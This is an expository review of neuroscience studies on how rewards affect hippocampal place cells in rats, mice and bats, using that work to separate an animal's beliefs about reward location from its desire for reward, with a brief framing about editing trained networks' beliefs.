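# How rewards reshape hippocampal spatial maps, and what this means for editing a trained network's beliefs

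## Place cells, remapping and what a value-free map would be

Mammals rely on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, to remember events and find their way around. In rats and mice, many hippocampal neurons fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. These neurons are called place cells, and the region where a cell fires is called its place field. In a small box, most place cells have a single field, and the fields of different cells are in different spots, so a few dozen cells are enough to give every position its own combination of active neurons. According to Moser (2018), this led John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel to propose that the hippocampus is the brain's map.

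Place cells also respond to rewards. Their fields can gather near a spot where the animal drinks, and some fields shift when the water moves. This complicates the idea that the brain represents the world separately from what the animal wants. It also raises the practical question of whether an animal's goal stays the same when an experimenter changes where the animal believes it is, or where it believes the reward is. Engineers can ask the same question about an artificial neural network trained to navigate a maze, because they can alter its internal activity while it runs. If the network then heads somewhere else, either its belief about where things are or its goal may have changed.

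### The hippocampus as a cognitive map

*The hippocampus as a spatial map* (O'Keefe and Dostrovsky, 1971) described 76 units (single neurons, as far as an electrode can isolate them) from 23 rats. The map idea rested on eight units that fired only or mostly when the rat was in a certain part of a small raised platform and facing a certain way. The clearest case was in CA1, the part of the hippocampus that most later recordings come from. It fired only when the rat faced the right way while an experimenter held the animal lightly by the shoulder, so even this cell did not respond to place alone. Another unit, in a neighboring region, fired when the rat sniffed at its own water dish but not at another rat's. When the experimenters covered the dish with a glass beaker, the unit fired at the rat's first visit, fired less at the second and then stopped until they removed the beaker.

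O'Keefe and Nadel (1979), summarizing their book, took the phrase "cognitive map" from the psychologist Edward Tolman and defined it as a set of place representations, together with the distances and directions between them. In their account, an animal builds the map by exploring and can then use it to work out where it is, where other things are, and how to get from one place to another by whatever route is open.

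Not all navigation needs a spatial map. A rat that reliably finds food in the right arm of a T-shaped maze may have learned to go to that place in the room, to turn right at the junction, or to approach some cue behind the arm. To check whether the rat learned the turn, O'Keefe and Nadel suggest moving the starting arm to the opposite side. A rat that learned the turn still turns right and ends up in the wrong arm, while a rat that learned the place turns left and finds the food.

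This is the classical version of a value-free map. Rewards appear on it as items, much as landmarks do, but hunger does not. In O'Keefe and Nadel's description, a hungry animal's brain checks the map for food, and if the map shows food somewhere, it helps generate the movements that take the animal there. In one of their examples, "go to place A to obtain water", the map contains the place and the water, while the thirst comes from outside the map.

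The classical theory therefore allows the map to mark reward. O'Keefe and Krupic (2021), in *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, go further and argue that if an animal is to use the map to decide which places to approach or avoid, place-cell firing should distinguish those places. They dispute a rival view, which they associate with Howard Eichenbaum and Neal Cohen, that the hippocampus handles relations among all sorts of things and space has no special status. On that view, some cells should respond to a smell, an object or a reward wherever the animal meets it. O'Keefe and Krupic reply that experimenters have often presented the stimulus in only one location, and that when they try several, the response almost always depends on place. The same problem applies to any report of a "reward cell". A neuron that fires at a baited well may respond to reward in general,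 or to that particular well when it is baited, and the experimenter has to move the reward to find out.

### Remapping

When a rat is moved from a round box to a rectangular one, some of its place cells go silent, others start firing, and each cell that is active in both boxes has a field in one that is unrelated to its field in the other. This is called global remapping. Latuske, Kornienko and colleagues (2018) point out in *Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin* that the group of cells active at any moment therefore identifies the box as well as the position within it.

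In rate remapping, the fields stay where they are and the cells fire more or less strongly inside them. Swapping black walls for white ones in the same room can cause this. Position is still easy to read from the cells, and their firing rates carry a second piece of information. In intermediate cases, some cells keep their fields and others change. For example, when experimenters varied both the color and the odor of a box, a few CA1 cells did not respond to any change, a few responded to only one of the two features, and most responded to the combination in ways that differed from cell to cell.

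Experience alone can also cause remapping, without any change in what the animal sees. Latuske and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats saw a black card in place of the familiar white one. On first exposure, most cells kept their usual pattern, allowing for a rotation. Over the following days, more and more of them switched to an unrelated pattern, although the black card stayed the same. This matters for rewards because in many of the reward experiments nothing visible marks where the reward is.

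### Electrodes and calcium imaging

Nearly all the evidence comes from two recording methods, which have different limitations. Electrodes record the electrical spikes of nearby neurons with very precise timing. They tend to favor large neurons that fire a lot, according to *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology*, and sorting the spikes by neuron can merge two cells into one.

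In calcium imaging, researchers make neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium flows into the cell, as it does after the cell fires, and watch the glow through a microscope. *Multiphoton imaging of hippocampal neural circuits* (Mizuta and Sato, 2024) describes how this is done in practice. CA1 lies more than a millimeter below the surface of a mouse's brain, so many laboratories remove the cortex above it and fit a small window. The mouse usually has its head fixed under the microscope and runs on a ball or treadmill through a virtual scene. Calcium rises slowly, and standard microscopes take at most tens of images per second, so the method has difficulty capturing very fast events, such as the brief bursts in which place cells replay an earlier path. But it can show hundreds or thousands of cells at once and follow the same ones over long periods, which helps researchers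 compare a cell's activity before and after a reward moves.

Electrode studies can sample far fewer cells than imaging studies. Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2019), in *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals*, recorded from the hippocampus of six rats with bundles of fine wires and analyzed about a hundred place cells in all. Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025), in *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, imaged an average of 954 CA1 cells per session in mice, of which 459 counted as place cells. If one cell in a hundred were of a special type, we would expect about one in the entire rat study and nine or ten in a single session of the mouse study. Failing to find rare cells with electrodes is therefore weak evidence that they are absent.

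But the rats were walking freely around an open arena, while the mice were running repeatedly along the same virtual corridor. When two such studies disagree, the recording method, the species or the task could be the reason. Neither recording method can be assumed to be the correct one. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* (Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods in the visual cortex of mice and concluded that neither gives a complete and unbiased picture of the neurons there.

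### Belief, value and two kinds of goal

Psychologists commonly explain action by two kinds of internal state. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) describes belief-like states, which specify which states of the world are most probable, and desire-like states, which specify which are most valuable. For example, a rat pulls a lever because it expects food to follow and is hungry.

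A belief is a system's representation of how the world is, in the form that guides its choices. It doesn't require words or awareness. Value is how much an outcome is worth to the system, regardless of how likely or how near it is. A rat does better to visit a well that gives water every time than one that gives water on one visit in ten, but a drink from either well is worth the same to the rat. Learning theorists often use "value" more broadly, to mean all the reward an animal can expect from a given position onward, which depends on the worth of the water, the odds of getting it and the length of the wait. A neuron that tracks this broader quantity may only be tracking distance.

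The word "goal" also has two meanings that need to be separated. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behavior, cites a standard definition of goals as internal representations of desired states, which can be outcomes, events or processes. This covers both a drink and the place where the drink is. A thirsty rat's ultimate goal is water. Its goal location is where it goes to get water, such as well 5 in a row of wells, and it cares about that well only because it believes it can get water there.

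A belief about reward is easily confused with wanting the reward, because the word "reward" is used for both. A rat's belief that water is at well 5 can be true or false, whereas its desire for water can't be either. If an experimenter moves the water to well 9 and the rat learns this, its belief and its goal location change, but its ultimate goal of getting water doesn't. If the experimenter instead leaves the water at well 5 and lets the rat drink its fill beforehand, the rat keeps its belief but no longer wants water. The rat stops running to well 5 in both cases, so this behavior alone doesn't show whether the belief or the desire changed. Testing the rat when it is thirsty again does, because it will run to well 9 in the first case and well 5 in the second.

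Experimental psychology has a formal version of this test. In *Actions and Habits*, Dickinson and Pérez count an action as goal-directed only if it depends on both a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action causes it. Experimenters test for the desire by changing the value of the outcome and checking whether the action changes. They test for the belief by checking whether that change depends on the link between the action and its outcome. Habits fail this joint test. A rat can keep running to a well out of habit, and its running is then poor evidence of what it believes or wants.

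### Four ways a map could depend on reward

Duvelle and colleagues concluded that place cells form a value-free "map", and that other parts of the brain assign value to the places on it. By value they meant the amount of food provided at a goal location. A map could be value-free in this sense and still depend on reward in other ways.

One is overrepresentation, in which the hippocampus might allot more place fields to the area around a reward than an even spread would give. Similarly, a street atlas can enlarge the city center without misplacing any street or marking the center as better than the suburbs. Such crowding shows that rewards influence where the map is more detailed, but not that any cell carries information about value. The apparent crowding could also be a measurement error. O'Keefe and Krupic warn that introducing a goal changes how an animal moves, including its speed, its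 direction and where it spends its time, and any of these can distort an estimate of where the cells fire.

Cells might instead use the reward as their reference point. An ordinary place cell might fire two meters from the start of a corridor, while a reward-referenced cell might fire one meter past the reward, wherever the reward is. Sosa and colleagues looked for such cells along a whole track, hypothesizing that the hippocampus keeps a map measured from the reward alongside one measured from the surroundings. If the firing locations of these cells were spread evenly along the track, they would not cluster around the reward. A cluster could also consist entirely of cells whose firing locations had drifted toward the reward and would stay behind when it moved.

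Some cells might signal that a location is a goal. O'Keefe and Krupic's strict criterion is that, in a maze with four goals, such a cell should fire at all four and nowhere else. A cell that fires at only one may be a place cell whose field happens to be there. When only one location is rewarded at a time, it is hard to distinguish a goal cell from a reward-referenced cell whose preferred distance from the reward is zero. Sosa and colleagues suspected that the reward cells in earlier reports were just the members of a larger reward-referenced population that fire nearest the reward. If so, dependence on the goal and dependence on distance from the reward are the same thing.

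Finally, firing might scale with what the reward is worth. The field would stay put and the coverage would stay even, but the cell would fire more at a well that gives three pellets than at a well that gives one. This would be a form of rate remapping, which is how *Correlates of reward-predictive value in learning-related hippocampal neural activity* interprets earlier reports of place cells whose rates followed reward expectation. But wall color also causes rate remapping, so a difference in rate between two wells isn't enough to show that the cell tracks value. The rat may behave differently at the richer well, or the cell's rate may reflect the number of pellets, which is a fact about the well, rather than how much the rat wants them. Feeding the rat beforehand would help separate number from value, since the well would still give three pellets but each would be worth less to the rat.

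These differences affect what an edit to the map would change. Crowding and a reward-based reference point are both compatible with a map that stores only where the reward is, which is a belief. Editing such a map might send a thirsty rat to the wrong well without making it any less thirsty. A goal signal is harder to classify, because "water is here" and "this is what to pursue" would produce the same firing for as long as the rat wants water. If firing scales with the reward's worth, the map itself would contain value, and editing it could also change how much the animal wants the reward, provided that the rest of the brain uses that part of the signal.

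Evidence for or against one of these dependences is not evidence for or against the others. In the task that Duvelle and colleagues used, a rat waited for two seconds in one of two unmarked zones, and food then dropped somewhere else in the arena. The zones stayed fixed while the reward varied between zero, one and three pellets, so the experiment could detect an effect of the reward's value but not whether place fields follow a reward to a new location. Sosa and colleagues moved the reward repeatedly but always gave their mice the same sugar water, so their experiment could show fields following the reward but very little about the effect of its value.

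## Where place fields gather and which cells fire at goals

If place fields gather near a reward, the cells might only be responding to its sight or smell. Experimenters avoid this problem by hiding the reward or keeping it out of reach while they record. Hollup and colleagues (2001) did both with rats in a ring-shaped water maze. *New excitement in cognitive space* (Moser and Paulsen, 2001) discusses their experiment among several attempts to find signs of memory in place-cell firing.

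### Crowding around hidden goals

Thirteen rats swam laps through a ring-shaped corridor of cloudy water. Their reward was a platform just under the surface where they could climb out. The experimenters raised the platform within reach only after at least one full lap, so every rat covered the whole ring. For nine of the rats, the platform was always in the same place. On test trials it stayed out of reach for the first minute, and the analysis used only that minute. The rats swam more slowly and spent more time at the platform's usual location, so they evidently remembered it.

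Hollup and colleagues divided the ring into six equal segments and assigned each of 80 CA1 cells to the segment where it fired most. The platform segment had 27 cells, about twice the 13 that an even spread would give, while the other segments had between 8 and 14. With twelve narrower segments, 19 cells fired most in the platform segment and between three and nine in each of the others. The excess appeared at all four platform positions but varied in size. An even spread across the twelve segments would put 8% of the cells in each, but the platform segment held 33% for one position and 15% for another.

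In four other rats, the experimenters changed the platform's position from trial to trial, and the fields did not gather anywhere. Hollup and colleagues concluded that the crowding appears only where a rat expects the platform. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because it rests on 28 cells. Six of them had fields in the segment where the platform had last been. An even spread would have put about five there, and an excess as large as in the other rats would have put about eight.

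It is also unclear what the extra cells were responding to. Of the 19 cells that peaked at the platform, 12 became less active once the rat climbed onto it, and one almost stopped firing. A cell like that may respond to the absence of something the rat expected rather than to the goal itself. O'Keefe described this kind of response in the 1970s.

These rats learned a single location over many trials, whereas Dupret and colleagues (2010) gave rats new hidden food locations to learn each day on a board full of holes. As the rats learned, place fields in CA1 shifted toward the new goals, but fields in CA3, a neighboring region that sends much of its output to CA1, did not. O'Keefe and Krupic put the share of goal cells in CA1 at up to 20% and say the shift depended on NMDA receptors, which neurons use to strengthen their connections. The difference between the regions is evidence that the crowding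 doesn't come only from how rats move near food, since we might expect that to cause crowding in CA3 as well.

*Remembering goal locations* (Poucet and Hok, 2017) reports that the new CA1 pattern came back when the rats recalled the goals, and that both its stability and its return depended on replay during brief bursts called sharp-wave ripples. This links the crowding of place fields around goals to the rat's memory of where the food is, which is a belief. The result is only weak evidence about value, since the experiment compared goals with other places and not good food with better food.

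### Experiments that found no crowding

Other experimenters looked for crowding and did not find it. Pfeiffer (2022), in *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples*, recorded from large groups of hippocampal cells while rats learned the location of a new goal well in each session. By the sixth trial the rats' paths to the well had stopped getting shorter, so they had learned where it was. But place fields did not accumulate at the well, and firing rates there did not rise. Instead, the cells represented the goal during ripples. The contrast with Dupret's result is striking because rats in both studies were quickly learning new goals.

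When Speakman and O'Keefe (1990) switched the goal in a plus-shaped maze, the place fields stayed where they were. Kobayashi and colleagues rewarded rats with electrical brain stimulation instead of food or drink. The fields did not shift while the rats foraged at random or shuttled between two goals, but 19% of cells shifted their fields in a harder task, where the rats had to return repeatedly to one chosen location. Duvelle and colleagues used a two-goal task that separated the goal from the food, and found no crowding of fields around the goals.

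Poucet and Hok suspect that fixed paths explain much of the disagreement. If a rat always starts from the same place and heads for the same goal, its cells may become more excitable toward the end of the run. They point out that rats ran fixed paths in both the ring maze and Dupret's task, but in Pfeiffer's task the rats also had to search for food at unpredictable wells, which would have made their paths more varied. This explanation fits the main cases, but none of these studies varied the paths while holding everything else constant.

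Crowding may also be temporary. When experimenters moved the platform in the ring maze, extra firing appeared at the new location and then faded as the rat got used to it. A study that recorded only well-trained animals could miss it. Moser and Paulsen propose that crowding depends on where the animal has to remember something. A rat in the ring maze recognizes the goal while swimming over it, whereas a rat in a maze with radiating arms chooses an arm in the center, away from the food.

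Gauthier and Tank (2018), in *A dedicated population for reward coding in the hippocampus*, suggest that crowding requires an unmarked reward that moves often, but some of the evidence does not fit. Hollup's platform never moved for the rats that showed crowding, and Gauthier and Tank's own mice had extra fields near the reward before anyone had moved it.

### How behavior can imitate a goal signal

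Animals linger near rewards. This does not directly inflate firing rates, which are spike counts divided by time, but an animal that lingers and turns around gives a weak or direction-sensitive cell more chances to show a field. Ripples also become more common when the animal stops to eat, and cells whose fields are elsewhere can fire during them. Xiao, Lin and Fellous (2020), in *Conjunctive reward–place coding properties of dorsal distal CA1 hippocampus cells*, found that ripples in awake rats generally occurred near the feeders, and they removed the spikes that fell within ripples before mapping any fields. If the animal approaches the reward the same way every time, the place, the direction of travel, the distance covered and the moment before stopping all coincide, and a cell that responds to any of them looks like a goal cell.

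Hollup and colleagues checked for several of these effects. The rats turned around more often near the platform, so the researchers repeated the count using only the usual swimming direction and still found 24 cells in the platform segment. The excess also remained when they used only the trial on which each rat had covered that segment least thoroughly. The brain rhythm that accompanies active movement continued as the rats passed over the platform, which is evidence against ripples as the cause.

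Their check on speed is less convincing. In the rats with a variable platform, they compared each cell's firing above and below the median swimming speed. The average ratio was 0.9, close to no difference, but the 95% interval ran from 0.2 to 4.5, so the test could have missed firing that was several times higher during slow swimming. Earlier research provides a better argument against speed, because it had found that place cells fire less when a rat moves slowly.

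### Firing at the goal outside the cell's own field

A place cell can also respond at a goal without having its field there. Hok and colleagues (2007) used a one-goal version of Duvelle's task, in which rats waited in an unmarked zone to release a food pellet at a random spot, so they came back to the zone from all over the arena and never had to eat in it. Place fields did not gather in the zone, but most place cells (84% in O'Keefe and Krupic's summary) fired a few extra spikes while the rat waited there, even though their main fields were elsewhere. Cells with no clear field also fired extra spikes there.

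The effect was weak in individual cells but consistent across the population, and it peaked about a second into the wait. Poucet and Hok suggest that it might reflect the rat's recognition that it is in the right place, its estimate of how long it has waited, or its expectation of food. They also suggest that experimenters could mistake these extra spikes for additional place fields, which could explain some reports of crowding.

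O'Keefe and Krupic think that slowing down and waiting may be the cause. The extra firing appeared in tasks with a two-second wait, but not in one with a one-second wait or in tasks with no required wait. They also suggest that some of it may come from ripples, although Poucet and Hok report that the extra firing in Hok's task did not come with more ripples. But waiting can't explain everything. In an experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, rats waited five seconds at each of several baited wells on a circular track. Cells began firing when the rats arrived and then slowed, and none fired at every goal, although the rats were doing the same thing at each one.

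In the same waiting task, the goal signal was much clearer in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, than in the hippocampus. About a quarter of the prefrontal cells had clear spatial fields, and those fields clustered around the goal zone. Poucet and Hok therefore propose that a network including both regions stores the memory of a goal's location. If they are right, the brain could mark the goal clearly even if the hippocampal map contained only a faint trace of it.

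### Cells tuned to the direction and distance of a goal

An animal also needs to know where the goal is before it arrives. Sarel and colleagues (2017) recorded from CA1 in flying bats and found cells whose firing depended on the angle between the bat's heading and the goal's direction. O'Keefe and Krupic report that 19% of cells were tuned this way. About 40% of those preferred headings toward the goal, while the rest preferred other angles, such as with the goal to one side. More than half of the direction-tuned cells also responded to the bat's location. Other cells fired at particular distances from the goal.

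Repeated paths are less of a problem in free flight, because the bats approached the goal from many angles and the distance cells fired in a consistent order whichever way the bats came. But the goal was visible, and the direction tuning was largely specific to one goal. Gauthier and Tank point out that it was unclear whether the distance cells would respond the same way to a different goal.

The evidence in rats is more mixed. Aoki and colleagues found direction tuning in only about 4% of CA1 cells when goals were in the four corners of a box. *Hippocampal CA1 activity correlated with the distance to the goal* reports that, in three rats whose food switched between two locations, activity across the population was higher when the rat was farther from the goal. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the cells simply fired more at the goal.

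Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, found that a CA1 place cell fires more for some directions of movement than for others within its field. They used a maze of hexagonal platforms that gives the rat a choice at each step and sends it along both direct and indirect routes. When they drew a cell's preferred direction at each location as an arrow, the arrows converged on a point. These points were spread around the maze, but their distribution centered near the goal, and they moved toward a new goal when the researchers changed it. A place cell can therefore carry information about where the goal is while having an ordinary field somewhere else, and earlier studies could have missed this information by mapping only where cells fire.

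### Reward cells in a virtual corridor

None of this shows that some cells specialize in goals. O'Keefe and Krupic counted 13 studies that reported goal-related firing and had the animal visit more than one goal. In 12 of them, the hippocampus represented the goals differently; the exception was Gauthier and Tank's experiment in mice. In one of the 12, which used a branching maze with four goals, 84% of cells had several fields, including at least one at a goal, but no cell fired at all four goals.

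Gauthier and Tank imaged CA1 and the subiculum, a neighboring region through which much of the hippocampus's output passes, while mice ran through a virtual corridor four meters long. The mice received a drop of water at 366 cm. The walls looked different at every point, but nothing about them made that spot stand out. Place fields covered most of the corridor evenly, with an excess centered just before the water.

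The extra fields could have been ordinary place fields that formed more readily near the water, or they could have depended on the water itself. To find out, Gauthier and Tank switched the water between 366 cm and 166 cm after each block of laps, without any signal to the mouse. In six mice, 3,842 cells had a field under both arrangements. Just over half of these cells kept their field within 50 cm of its old position, and in about 40% the field moved to an apparently random position. But 4.2%, or about 160 cells (0.8% of all the cells recorded), fired near the water wherever it was. Most cells whose fields started out near the water either stayed with the wall patterns or moved with the reward, and few ended up in between. Those that moved with the reward are reward-relative cells, although Gauthier and Tank looked only for ones that fire close to the reward.

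Moving the water within one corridor can't show whether the same cells would fire near it in another, so Gauthier and Tank trained five more mice to switch between the original corridor and a shorter one with no wall patterns in common. Most place cells remapped globally. If the reward-relative cells had also been reassigned, a cell that fired near the water in one corridor could have had its field anywhere in the other. If they had not, the same cells would fire near the water in both corridors, with no excess of cells that did so in only one. The data matched the second prediction, with a statistical fit attributing 100% of the excess of cells firing near the water to cells that did so in both corridors (95% interval 99.6% to 100%).

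That figure covers only cells with a field in both corridors. Many cells had a field in just one, and extending the result to them required an assumption about how place cells remap. Xiao and colleagues later reported a continuum between place cells and reward cells in rats, so the sharp division is disputed.

The mice slowed to a walk before the water arrived and often licked the spout. Many of the cells that fired before the reward did so at a consistent point after the slowing began, so they might have been responding to the animal's movements. Gauthier and Tank found evidence against this. Some of the earliest cells became active one or two seconds before the mouse slowed. When the mice paused elsewhere in the corridor, almost always without licking, the cells were no more active than during ordinary running. Once the water arrived, licking became more than four times as frequent, while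 the cells' activity fell by nearly half.

The cells might still have responded to the combination of slowing, walking and licking. Gauthier and Tank could test this because the mice sometimes slowed down and licked at the location that had given water in the previous block but no longer did. In one session, the mouse's speed was almost identical at the two locations, but the cells were more than twice as active when it was approaching the current reward location. The difference was larger across all the mice, although for that comparison Gauthier and Tank chose walks with matching speeds by hand. Differences in lick rate did not explain the difference in activity either.

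These mistakes also make it harder to treat the cells as the mouse's belief about where the water is. A mouse that slows down and licks at the old location is acting as though water will arrive there. If these cells carried the belief behind that behavior, they should have been active, but they were comparatively quiet. Gauthier and Tank suggest that the cells' activity might track how confident the mouse is. Alternatively, the brain may have several systems for predicting reward, and the hippocampus may contribute to only some of the predictions. In that case, changing the activity of these cells might not change everything the mouse expects. The experiment couldn't test whether the cells also respond to the reward's value, because every reward was the same four-microliter drop of water.

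## What the map does when the reward moves

Gauthier and Tank looked only for cells that fire close to the water, so their experiment didn't show whether moving a reward also shifts fields that are farther from it. Sosa and colleagues designed their experiment to test this.

### A hidden reward zone

Eleven mice ran along a 450 cm virtual track lined with towers and striped walls. Licking the spout within an unmarked 50 cm zone gave them a drop of sugar water. The zone could start at 80, 200 or 320 cm. After each lap, the screens went gray for a varying time, and then the mouse started again from the beginning.

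The mice spent two days learning the first zone. On day 3, after 30 laps, the researchers moved the zone without changing anything the mice could see. For the next ten laps, a mouse that ran through the new zone without licking still got its drop at the far end, so it could discover the change by accident. The researchers moved the zone seven times in 14 days, and on day 8 they also replaced the virtual surroundings when they moved it. They withheld the water at random on about 15% of laps. After each move, the mice licked in many places at first, but usually by the end of the session they licked mostly just before the new zone.

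### Fields that keep their distance from the reward

When the reward zone moved and the surroundings stayed the same, 21.4% of place cells were track-relative, meaning that their fields stayed put. The share of place cells that were reward-relative rose from 13.7% on the first move to 19.4% on the last. About 12% of place cells shifted to a spot unrelated to the reward, another 18% gained or lost a field, and nearly a third changed too irregularly to classify. Place cells always change somewhat over a session, but they changed more here than in three mice whose reward never moved, and less than when the surroundings changed too.

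To decide which cells followed the reward, Sosa and colleagues treated the track as a circle and measured how far each cell's peak lay from the start of the reward zone, before and after the move. They left out the track-relative cells. On the first move, this distance changed by no more than 50 cm for 453 of the remaining 1,082 cells (42%). On the last move, the same was true of 645 of 1,153 (56%). Fields scattered evenly around the circle would give about 22%. Because real fields don't scatter evenly, the researchers also simulated random remapping, and the real share was higher than the simulated one too.

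The excess included cells far from the reward. The researchers repeated the count without the cells near the zone, gradually widening the excluded stretch, and by the last move the excess extended along nearly the whole track. They also trained a decoder, a program that used the cells' activity to estimate how far the mouse was from the reward. A decoder trained on laps before the move worked on laps after it when it used the reward-relative cells, but failed when it used the other groups. Some of this success follows from how the researchers had picked the cells, but the range over which the estimates beat chance is still informative. It ran from about 105 cm before the start of the zone to about 153 cm after it.

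A cell could pass these tests by measuring how far the mouse has run since its last drink. The gray interval between laps helps rule this out, because the mouse ran a different distance in it each time. In about 93% of the reward-relative cells, that distance did not predict how the cell's firing varied on the next lap. When the surroundings changed on day 8, the share of track-relative cells fell to 8.4% but the share of reward-relative cells did not fall, which is further evidence that the reward-relative cells use the reward as their reference.

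On this track, the fields crowded near the reward were mostly ones that would move with it. Reward-relative fields crowded between about 50 cm before the start of the reward zone and about 70 cm after it, while track-relative fields crowded at the two ends of the track. The crowding near the reward grew over the two weeks, but the share of reward-relative fields farther away held steady. Sosa and colleagues suspect that withholding the water on some laps made the crowding stronger, which could help explain why other laboratories found none.

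### Speed, licking and missing rewards

Like Gauthier and Tank, Sosa and colleagues had to find out whether the cells were only responding to the way mice slow down and lick near the water. One way they checked was to compare laps with and without water. A mouse that gets no drop speeds up again sooner, so the researchers stretched and compressed the timing of the laps until the running speeds matched, then compared the activity of the reward-relative cells that peaked after the start of the zone. Some of these cells did follow the mouse's speed. But as a group they fired more after a drop than after a missing one, and the difference was clear in nine of the eleven mice. Speed alone can't explain this difference, because the speeds were matched. These cells also do more than mark a location, since the mouse was in the same place with or without the drop.

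For the other check, the researchers used a regression to predict each cell's activity from six quantities: the mouse's position on the track, its position relative to the reward, whether it had received water on that lap, its speed, its acceleration and its licking. They then removed one quantity at a time and measured how much worse the prediction became. For 81.3% of the track-relative cells, position on the track mattered most. Among the reward-relative cells, position relative to the reward mattered most for 32.8%, speed for 21.3%, position on the track for 17.6% and the receipt of water for 14.0%. Licking and acceleration contributed little.

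These percentages cover only the 2,122 of 5,979 reward-relative cells whose activity the regression predicted reasonably well. In about 56% of those, position relative to the reward ranked first or second among the predictors. Sosa and colleagues estimate that such cells make up about 9% of all place cells, which seems to assume that the poorly predicted cells divide the same way. So a reward-based map probably exists, but the headline figure of 13.7% to 19.4% includes many cells that respond at least as much to something else. The researchers acknowledge that slowing down and nearing the reward are so closely linked on a straight track that no analysis can fully separate them.

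### Whether the cells or the behavior change first

If reward-relative firing reflects where the mouse believes the water is, it should change no later than the mouse's behavior does. To check this, the researchers compared the cells' activity on each lap with the typical patterns from before and after the move, and estimated the lap on which the activity switched from one to the other. They did the same for licking and running speed.

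On average, the reward-relative cells switched about two laps before the licking did. When the reward moved toward the start of the track, the cells switched 4.4 laps before the running speed profile, but when it moved toward the end, the two switched at almost the same time. Cells whose fields appeared after the move changed later than the behavior, so they are poor candidates for guiding it.

This order could partly explain why, in Gauthier and Tank's data, reward cells were fairly quiet when a mouse slowed and licked at the location that had just stopped giving water. If the cells switch a lap or two before the licking does, the mouse will spend those laps licking at the old location while its reward cells already fire at the new one. A mouse might also keep checking the old location after it has learned the new one, because a few extra licks take little effort.

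The firing changes before the licking does, but that order doesn't establish that the cells cause the change in behavior. Another part of the brain could learn the new reward location, then update the hippocampus quickly and change the licking more slowly. Cells whose firing moved to spots unrelated to the reward also switched slightly before the behavior or together with it, so an early switch is not unique to the cells that follow the reward. Sosa and colleagues conclude only that the firing changes early enough to inform the mouse's behavior.

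### Dedicated cells or flexible recruitment

Gauthier and Tank called their reward cells a dedicated population because the same cells fired near the water in two different corridors. Sosa and colleagues followed individual cells from one move of the reward to the next, usually two days later, and found considerable turnover. Cells that had been silent, unstable or unrelated to the reward became reward-relative, more often as training went on. Some track-relative cells also became reward-relative, at a steady rate. Reward-relative cells became more likely to stay that way as the mouse gained experience.

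Reward-relative and track-relative cells were also mixed together at all depths of CA1, although earlier work had suggested that goal-related cells lie deeper. These labels may fit individual fields better than whole cells. Among reward-relative cells with two fields, the distance one field moved did not predict the distance the other moved, so a single neuron can have one field tied to the reward and another tied to the track.

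Much of the disagreement disappears when we separate changes over laps from changes over days. Gauthier and Tank moved the water back and forth between blocks of laps. Over that span, the reward-relative cells of mice on the newer track also kept their firing order when the reward moved, even into new surroundings. The turnover appeared over days and was greatest among the cells that Gauthier and Tank had not counted. Reward-relative cells that fired close to the reward were the most likely to stay reward-relative, so a study restricted to cells within 25 cm of the water would pick out the most stable ones.

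The turnover is also not specific to reward cells. Track-relative cells turned over too, as did place cells in the mice whose reward never moved, though slightly less. Place cells in general change their firing over days, so a dedicated class of reward cells could exist and still drift. But the lack of anatomical separation and the steady recruitment of new cells both favor the flexible account, at least for CA1. Because of the turnover, an experimenter who wanted to change where a mouse expects water would have to find the relevant cells again each day.

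A cell that fires near the reward can also change what it responds to as the reward becomes familiar. Mohammad Yaghoubi, Mark Brandon and colleagues studied this in mice in *Predictive Coding of Reward in the Hippocampus* (*Nature*, 2026). In PsyPost's *hippocampal neurons shift their activity backward in time to anticipate rewards*, Brandon explains that neurons start to respond earlier as an outcome becomes expected. A neuron that fires when the mouse gets water early in training might later fire before the water arrives. Brandon attributes the shift to learning from prediction errors, the differences between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets. McGill University presents the result as evidence that the hippocampus uses memory and context to anticipate outcomes.

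Sosa and colleagues saw no such drift in the average position of the reward-relative fields, although the fields of individual cells near the reward did move closer to the start of the zone over the days. Their mice had to learn a new reward location every few days and sometimes received no reward at the correct one, so the reward may never have become predictable enough for the firing to move earlier.

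### Moving the goal on the honeycomb maze

On a straight track the mouse always faces the same way, so experimenters can't tell whether a cell's firing depends on the direction of the goal. On the hexagonal platforms of the honeycomb maze, a rat looks around before each step, which let Ormond and O'Keefe measure firing when the rat faced away from the goal as well as toward it. They call the point where a cell's preferred directions converge a convergence sink. Of 456 CA1 place cells from five rats, 142 (31%) had one. Some sinks lay off the maze, but in four of the five rats they were densest around the goal.

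When the researchers chose a new goal platform, four rats learned it within one session. The sinks then gathered around the new goal, mostly because some cells lost a sink and others gained one. Before the change, 109 of 331 place cells had a sink, and afterward 81 of 347 did. Only 28 cells had a sink both times, and in 64% of them the sink moved toward the new goal.

The place fields themselves hardly responded. The cells with sinks had fields that clustered around the original goal, and these fields shifted only slightly toward the new one after the change. The fields of the other place cells did not shift toward it. Ormond and O'Keefe infer that fields reorganize more slowly than directional firing does. This would fit the results from the virtual track, where a mouse ran about 50 laps after each time the reward moved, while the rats on the honeycomb maze made 13 recorded trips to each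 goal, with some training in between. But the species, the recording method and the freedom of movement also differ, so the number of trips may not explain the different results.

The sinks depended on what the rat was doing. When the same rats searched the fully raised maze for scattered food, only 51 of 394 place cells (13%) had a sink, and these sinks were no denser around the goal platform than expected by chance. The rats presumably still remembered where that platform was. If so, the sinks are closer to a record of what the animal is pursuing at the moment than of everything it believes about where food is. But there may be a simpler explanation, since food was all over the maze and the rats' beliefs about where to find it had therefore changed too, as had the layout of the platforms.

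When a rat faced the goal, its cells with sinks fired less before a wrong choice than before a correct one, even in the four seconds before the next pair of platforms started to rise, when the rat could not yet know its options. Before wrong choices, the rats also spent less of those four seconds facing the goal. Here too, the rat could have lost track of where the goal was, or it could have known but been briefly interested in something else.

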